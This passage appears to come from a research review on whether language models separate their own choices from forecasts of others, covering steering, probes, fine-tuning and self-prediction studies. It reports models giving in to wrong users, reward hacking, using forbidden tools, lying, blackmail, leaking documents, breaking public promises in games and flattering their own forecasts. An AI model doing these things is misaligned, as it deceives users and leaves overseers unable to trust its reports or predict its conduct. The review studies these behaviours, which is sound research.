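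That is a reasonable first result, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Sun and Zhang describe each vector as a plain average of differences, not adjusted for its length, so the same strength setting may have a stronger effect with one vector than with the other. A vector made from instructions about predicting others might also work better on prediction questions only because it captures the language of predicting.

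They also don't report how the expectation vector affects the model's own gifts. If making the model more optimistic about others also made it give more, its giving would depend on its expectations, and the separation would hold in only one direction. The predictions were about "Agent 2", which could be another AI, so they may be weak evidence of what the model expects of people.

### Telling beliefs apart

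Researchers can also look for separate representations with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes on Mistral 7B as it processed short stories. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking, so she wrongly believes the pitcher still contains oat milk.

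Many of the model's attention heads (parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) showed whether a statement about the pitcher was true for someone who knows the whole story. A group of heads in the middle layers also showed what Noor believes, with an accuracy above 80%, but most heads did not. When Zhu and colleagues steered the model towards "true for the character, false in fact", its accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on questions about mistaken characters and fell from 95% to 85% on questions about characters who were right.

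A model can represent someone else's view alongside the facts, and use it. The researchers describe the all-knowing view as the model's own, but their labels record only what is true in the story. Tracking what a character has seen is also a different skill from separating the model's own generosity from its estimate of other people's.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, recorded four open models playing 144 two-player games. In all four, a probe could detect whether the payoffs favoured the action that game theory prescribes. The strength of this signal helped predict the choice, after accounting for the payoffs themselves, in only one model, the post-trained Qwen2.5. The base version of Qwen2.5 made almost the same choices, but its signal had no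 such link to them.

Two models can therefore give the same answers through different internal processes, and the same stored knowledge can produce different answers. Ferraz and colleagues also found that a probe could not decode the opponent's incentive better than chance, although the prompt stated both players' payoffs. If a model barely represents what its opponent stands to gain, its own choice may not depend on a prediction of what the opponent will do. But the probes were linear and this comparison used only the last layer, so the information could be encoded nonlinearly or elsewhere in the model.

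### Training GPT-4o to be selfish or moral

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters rather than its temporary activations. Lu and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o on 400 worked examples of sequential prisoner's dilemmas each. The selfish version learned to maximise its own points. The moral version learned to give equal weight to its own points and to what it would earn if its partner followed the same strategy. Both sets of examples assumed that other players cooperate at the rates reported for people in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment. The table compares these assumed rates with the models' choices and predictions after training, averaged over six versions of the game.

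| Decision | Assumed in training | Untuned model expected | Selfish version did | Selfish version expected | Moral version did | Moral version expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first | 33% | 53% | 100% | 50% | 98% | 85% |
| Cooperate after cooperation | 28% | 67% | 0% | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| Cooperate after defection | 11% | 33% | 0% | 46% | 6% | 17% |

Neither version adopted the assumed rates as its own forecast. Untuned GPT-4o returned cooperation 98% of the time. The selfish version never did, but it still predicted that half of the others would, and its forecast changed by only 17 points. This looks like separation between what the model predicts of others and what it does itself, although the forecasts aren't impressive. In every version of the game they averaged between 44% and 51%, about what random guessing would give.

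The moral version's forecasts moved much closer to its own behaviour. In five versions of the dilemma it always or nearly always returned cooperation, and it predicted that about 90% of others would too. In the sixth it returned cooperation only 32% of the time and predicted that 30% of others would. The same happened in the ultimatum game, which wasn't in its training. Offered 15 points out of 100, it accepted 2% of the time and predicted that 5% of others would accept. In the human experiment, 81% of people accepted.

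The moral training may have directly taught the model to give its own strategy when asked about someone else's, because half of each calculation was based on what would happen if the partner played the same strategy. Stating its decisions before its forecasts could also contribute.

Training a model's preferences can therefore change its forecasts a little or a lot, depending on what the training rewards. But fine-tuning can change parameters throughout the model, so these results can't show whether choices and forecasts use the same internal representations.

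### The missing experiment

A full test would use one model and two steering vectors. The own-giving vector would come from comparing runs in which the model gave a lot with runs in which it gave little. The forecast vector would come from comparing high and low forecasts of what people give. Neither needs an assigned character. Researchers would then take four measurements:

| | Model's own gift | Model's forecast of people's gifts |
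|---|---|---|
| Steer with the own-giving vector | 1 | 2 |
| Steer with the forecast vector | 3 | 4 |

Measurements 1 and 4 show whether each vector changes the answer it is meant to change. Measurements 2 and 3 show how much it also changes the other answer, and they can't be interpreted if the vectors fail the first test. Sun and Zhang's results cover 1, 2 and 4, with forecasts about "Agent 2" instead of people.

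| Own-giving vector changes the forecast? | Forecast vector changes the gift? | Simplest reading |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model can change either one without the other |
| Yes | No | The model's forecasts draw on its own tendency |
| No | Yes | The model gives what it thinks people give, following a descriptive norm |
| Yes | Yes | Both answers depend on one shared quantity, or the two vectors are too alike |

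The results would probably be a matter of degree. A simple score for the own-giving vector is the change in the forecast divided by the change in the gift. If steering lowers the gift from 46% to 26% and the forecast from 42% to 38%, the score is 4/20 = 0.2. If the forecast instead falls to 24%, the score is 18/20 = 0.9. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much spillover to expect from any disturbance to the model.

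The dictator game suits this test better than the trust game. In the trust game, a link between expectations and behaviour could simply be sensible strategy, so it would not show that the model had confused other people with itself. It would also make sense to steer Llama downwards, because its default gift is already close to the generous character's and leaves little room for an increase.

A vector that merely favours larger numbers could produce a yes in both columns. To check for this, researchers could also ask the model what percentage of people keep everything. The answer should fall if the own-giving vector makes the model expect more generosity, and rise if the vector only favours larger numbers.

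They would also need to deal with overlap between the two vectors. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) steers Qwen3.5 9B towards one behaviour and measures another, subtracting the part of the first behaviour's vector that points along the second's. If the spillover disappears after the same subtraction but the gift still changes, the own-giving vector contains something that affects only the gift. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) compares sparse-autoencoder features, linear probes and persona prompts as ways to steer. Repeating the four measurements with more than one of these would show whether the result depends on the steering method.

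The model should forecast how people behaved in experiments with known results, such as the 106 public sets of dictator-game instructions. Otherwise, a steering vector that makes the model stingier could also lower a forecast that was too generous, and this spillover would look like an improvement. Checking whether the steered model still ranks the experiments correctly would help distinguish spillover from real improvement, but only if the model could rank them before steering, which GPT-4 could not.

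Steering might change a model's prediction about people without changing its own choice, or the reverse, even if both draw on the same knowledge. The model might look up one shared estimate in an early layer and then adjust it separately for "you" and for "people". Steering in a late layer, after the two calculations have split, would then change only one answer. Researchers would therefore have to steer at many layers. If the answers change together when early layers are steered and separately when late layers are, the model probably uses a single store of knowledge in two ways.

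## How well models forecast their own choices

Steering requires access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for a model like GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5. But anyone can ask such a model what it would do, and developers would like to rely on the answer in situations that are too expensive or dangerous to stage. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether these answers are reliable. They measured how often models did something under many conditions, asked the models to forecast those rates, and compared the models' forecasts with forecasts that don't depend on self-knowledge.

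### A model that gives up correct answers

One of the nine evaluations measures sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user who is wrong. A model answers multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, such as law or chemistry, and the user then insists that a different option is correct. The model's sycophancy rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it abandons. If it gets 15 of 20 law questions right and abandons 6 of those answers, its rate for law is 40%.

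The self-forecast question describes a user objecting to the model's answer and asks in how many of 100 such situations the model would change it. Llama 3.3 70B answered 0 for every subject, and Blandfort and Pawar scored constant forecasts like this as a correlation of zero. When Llama saw the exact questions with the user's objection and forecast its reaction to each one, its forecasts correlated 0.20 with its behaviour. The average rate at which the other models gave in to the objection in each subject predicted Llama's behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.37.

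The other evaluations cover exam accuracy, demographic bias in decisions such as loans, picking a wrong exam answer because it earns more points (reward hacking), using forbidden tools under pressure, and lying under pressure. Two more use a simulated airline help desk to test whether a model breaks company rules or hands the customer to a human. The last one puts the model in extreme scenarios where it can resort to blackmail or leak documents. Blandfort and Pawar compared 15 prediction methods on these evaluations, using 12 model configurations. Six are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning.

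### "You" and "capable AI agents in general"

A model's forecasts can correlate with its behaviour even if it knows nothing particular about itself. For example, most assistants may give in more readily on legal questions than on arithmetic, and a model could forecast this from what it has read about AI assistants. To test for self-knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar also asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If a model knows something about itself, its forecasts should be more accurate when the question is about "you".

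| What the forecast is based on | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about "you" | 0.04 |
| Same description, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's own record in other conditions, read by the model | 0.19 |
| Same record, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.28 |
| The exact test items, asked about "you" | 0.24 |
| Same items, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
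| Same items, other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

More information improves the forecasts, but those about "you" are never the best in their group. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. Its 95% interval includes an advantage of at most 0.03 for the question about "you", so any self-knowledge that question draws out must be slight.

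The table's 0.35 for other models' answers partly reflects averaging, which cancels the quirks of single answers. For a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar also scored each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of the others, so they described other models almost as well as they described the model that gave them.

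Tests with records of past behaviour lead to the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4, which was not among the models tested, made better use of a model's record than the model itself did. To check whether Sonnet 4 was just better at reading records, Blandfort and Pawar had six models read each other's. On average, the models forecast no better from their own record than from another model's (0.24 against 0.25).

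### Was there anything to know?

These comparisons mean little for behaviour that all models share. If every model fails the same exam subjects, a description of AI in general is also a perfect description of each model. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of a model's behaviour is its own. With $r_{\text{pool}}$ for the correlation between one model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and $c$ for the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows, the share specific to the model is

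$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2.$$

If the other models' average correlates 0.6 with a model's behaviour and noise caps any correlation at 0.9, the share of the model's non-noise variation that the average leaves unexplained is $1 - (0.6/0.9)^2 \approx 0.56$. This share was estimated at about 0.04 for exam accuracy and 0.10 for reward hacking, so models had almost nothing distinctive to know about themselves in those two areas. It was about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules, but self-forecasts of that behaviour reached only 0.01 from a description and 0.11 from the opening of each case, although a forecaster who sees only the opening also has to guess how a long conversation will go.

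Seeing the exact items added a little information that the other models' behaviour didn't provide. With that behaviour held constant, forecasts about "you" still had a correlation of 0.12 with what the model did, mostly from demographic bias and sycophancy. Reading a question may trigger the same processing as answering it, which wouldn't require the model to know anything about itself. In an earlier check on exam accuracy, models asked to predict the results of a different, named model gave predictions that matched their own results better than that model's.

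Larger models didn't forecast their own choices detectably better than smaller ones. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the difference was 0.02 (interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed.

### The flattering shift

Models' forecasts did change when the question was about "you" instead of AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models forecast rates for themselves that were 15 points lower when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they forecast higher rates for themselves. The table shows how far the forecasts for "you" and for AI agents in general were above or below the measured rates when models had only a description.

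| Behaviour | Forecast about "you" | Forecast about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | −8 points | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking the airline's rules | −12 | −5 |
| Using forbidden tools | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaks and similar | −33 | −17 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | −8 | −15 |

Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking a model about AI agents in general rather than about "you", because this removes much of the self-flattery without making forecasts less accurate. For forbidden tools, lying and blackmail, the general question gave more accurate forecasts, though they were still 17 to 35 points too low. For reward hacking, forecasts from the question about "you" were about right on average, while those from the general question were 31 points too high. Over all nine evaluations, the average miss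 was 25 points for the question about "you" and 27 for the general one, so the general question reduced the bias but did not make the typical forecast more accurate. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results and describe it as exploratory.

The two questions may not measure the same thing. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly 0, compared with 49% of the answers about AI agents. Asked "would you lie?", a model tends to state a policy ("I would not"), while "how many AI agents would lie?" calls for an estimate. Listeners understand that a person who says "I don't lie" is usually stating a principle, but a developer may mistake a model's 0 for a forecast.

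### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar then measured how four open models answered yes-or-no questions, trained each one to state its own rate of yes answers for groups of similar questions, and tested it on groups it hadn't seen. They focused on how much more readily a model endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means saying yes than when it means saying no, a tendency that differs a lot between models. Training raised the correlation between Llama 3.3 70B's forecasts and its actual tendency from 0.46 to 0.93, and the other three models' forecasts improved too.

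But the training also changed the tendency, by 0.27 on average for Llama and only 0.05 for Gemma. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a tuned model's forecasts partly describe its behaviour before tuning. According to the labels in their table, that is clearly true only of Qwen2.5 72B, whose forecasts correlated 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. Llama's forecasts correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old behaviour (0.74), although its tendency had changed the most.

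The improvement hardly generalised. Gemma's forecasts of its own demographic bias improved by 0.41, but about 0.12 of that came from its behaviour becoming more like that of other models and so easier to predict. Its score for forecasting its own sycophancy fell from −0.11 to −0.34. No training method improved forecasts on every evaluation.

### The earlier evidence for self-knowledge

The best-known evidence that models can predict their own behaviour comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues' *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on those same examples. Both then predicted what the first model would do with new prompts. A typical question asked the model to suppose it had been given a list of animals to continue, and to predict the second letter of its answer. Asking about a property of the answer matters because a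 model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical and just continue the list.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, the advantage can't come from one model being better at everything. Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour, without giving it any examples of the new self-predictions. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

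Later work suggests that models may predict themselves well because of similarity rather than special access to their own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one group found models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that self-prediction fits this trend, since a model is most similar to itself. If this explanation is right, a close copy of Llama would have predicted Llama almost as well as Llama did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence that models have special access to their own workings mixed. It cites a study in which a model's judgments about whether a sentence was grammatical tracked its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did.

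Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training with four models and got the improvement that Binder and colleagues had reported. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its next answer rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its forecasts of how often it would act in a given way across situations barely changed (0.18 before training and 0.19 after). Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model has already begun to compute its next answer as it reads the prompt, so training only has to teach it to report that answer. They suggest that a rate over hundreds of situations, by contrast, isn't present in the model at any one moment. They propose testing this by looking for a model's own rates in its internal activity.

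The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Trained models can report something about the short answer they are about to give. Blandfort and Pawar's controls don't contradict that finding, but they count against treating it as evidence that a model knows its habits. Binder and colleagues had seen a hint of this limit. When they trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer after the question "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time, no better than GPT-4o at 76.5%. Their models also failed to predict anything about longer answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write.

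### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish between stated preferences (what people say they want) and revealed preferences (what they choose when they face the trade-off). *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model states when asked a general question with the decisions it makes in detailed cases.

Several studies find that models' descriptions of themselves don't reliably match their behavior. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 25 models rate how well statements about four personality traits described them, then put them in scenarios built from the same statements. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait than other models often didn't show more of it in the scenarios. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with their behavior on tasks.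 More agreeable people tend to be more sycophantic, and people with more self-control tend to take fewer risks, but both links were weak or absent in the models.

Broad personality questionnaires predict behaviour imprecisely in people too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) tests whether the questionnaires are at fault by comparing broad questions with questions about a particular behaviour, asked either in the same session as the task or in a separate one. The session matters because a model that can reread its stated intention may act on it simply to stay consistent.

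Other studies report that stated preferences do predict behaviour in particular settings. Blandfort and Pawar cite five of them, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute, and argue that this literature lacks a control, meaning a forecast made without consulting the model. If every model says it would sooner lie to protect a patient than to close a sale, and every model does lie more often for the patient, then each model's statement predicts any other model's behaviour as well as its own. An accurate prediction is therefore not enough to show that the model has looked inward. The statements are still useful to someone who wants to know where lying is likely, but they are little help in choosing between two models, because both will describe themselves in nearly the same way.

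### Do models overstate their generosity?

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, comes closest to testing how well models forecast their own choices about giving and helping. The study had 24 models rate their own altruism on 15 items and then make 17 choices between a selfish and an altruistic option, such as keeping $10 or splitting it equally with an anonymous person. On average, the models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic but chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Eighteen models overrated themselves by more than 5 percentage points. Grok 4 Fast had the widest gap, rating itself 89% but choosing the altruistic option 56% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the altruistic option slightly more often (85%) than its self-rating suggested (81%).

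The 12-point gap is in the same direction as the flattering shift in Blandfort and Pawar's data, but its size is hard to interpret because the 77.5% comes from agreement ratings, not forecasts of choices. The models averaged 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, which Andric converted to $(5.65 - 1)/6 = 77.5\%$. A model that agrees fairly strongly with a statement about generosity hasn't predicted that it will pick the generous option in 77.5% of cases. Andric recommends asking models to predict their own behaviour, which these items didn't do.

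The prompt told the model that it was advising a friend, so its choices were about how generous someone else should be. In one scenario, a stranger is drowning and the friend can wait for help or swim out. Advice to wait is scored as selfish, though the reason for it may be the friend's safety. Andric also dropped an earlier version with a balanced third option because every model chose that option every time, so the gap depends on leaving it out.

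Across the 24 models, the correlation between how altruistic a model rated itself and how altruistically it acted was 0.36, which isn't statistically significant with so few models. This number isn't comparable with Blandfort and Pawar's, which measure whether a model knows under which conditions it behaves worse.

### Promises as forecasts

In games with messages, a model may announce what it is going to do. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) tested several models in a game where each could contribute up to 20 tokens to the group. Without messages, a Qwen model contributed nothing and a Grok model cooperated in 16% of cases. When the models could send messages, Qwen explicitly promised specific contributions 143 times and broke about 19 of those promises (13.3%), a far higher rate than any other model's. Grok hardly deceived anyone, even though it had rarely cooperated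 without messages.

A model's public promise is a poor forecast of its choice because the promise may be meant to make others cooperate. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, over ten rounds of six games. When a model departed from its announcement, it had usually already planned to do so in private. Where deception was most common, this was true in more than 90% of cases. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. The private plans predicted the models' actions better than the announcements did, but a plan written moments before acting is closer to an early version of the decision than to a forecast.

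In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, nine models departed from their announced moves in 56.6% of scenarios on average. The researchers had assigned those announcements, so the paper offers no evidence on how well models forecast their own choices.

A model's choice can differ from its forecast because it has confused the options, not because it was dishonest. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes a Claude model that, in a series of repeated games, proposed cooperating on Option B and then defected while its partner cooperated. In another exchange, Claude called mutual Option A cooperation, when Option A was defection. A GPT-5.5 agent, by contrast, said that it wanted to rebuild trust, and both players then cooperated. Anyone scoring self-forecasts in games first has to check that the model knows which option is which.

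### From nine evaluations to games

Lying under pressure is the closest of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations to the moral situations in economics. None of them involves dividing money or cooperating with a partner. On lying, forecasts about "you" correlated 0.08 with behaviour when based on a description and 0.20 when based on the exact items, compared with 0.37 for the items about AI agents in general. This gives some reason to doubt a model's account of when it would cheat in a die-roll task. It is weaker evidence about gifts, which carry no risk of self-incrimination.

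How much the result carries over should depend on how much models differ in a game. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 96% of the time even with reasoning, while o1 cooperated only 16% of the time. A single forecast for AI agents in general can't be right for both, so self-knowledge would give a model a clear advantage, and a wrong forecast would suggest that the model lacks it. In Huang and colleagues' dictator game, nine proprietary models probably all gave half, so each could forecast its own choice correctly without self-knowledge.

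A game played once is short, similar to the tasks on which Binder and colleagues' trained models did well. Asking a model "how much would you give?" and then having it give is a weak test. The two prompts are nearly the same, so the answers may match only because the model played the game both times. A useful question has to cover more than one decision. A researcher could ask how many times out of 100 the model would open with cooperation across different payoffs, ask the same about AI agents in general in another conversation, and then run the games.

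No published study appears to have done this with a model answering as itself. GPT-4o would be hard to test this way because it cooperated on its first move at least 94% of the time in every version of Lu and colleagues' dilemma. A correlation across such similar rates would mostly measure noise, so a researcher could only score how close the model's forecast rate was to its actual rate. Li and Shirado's reasoning models also had cooperation rates near 0 or 100%, so the test would need payoffs that change the model's choices.

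Games of many rounds are probably harder to forecast, as the airline cases were, because a model has to predict its partner's moves as well as its own. Models should again forecast better behavior than they show wherever one option is clearly the decent one. They would underestimate their harmful conduct and overestimate how much they share, unless they already share as much as anyone could ask.
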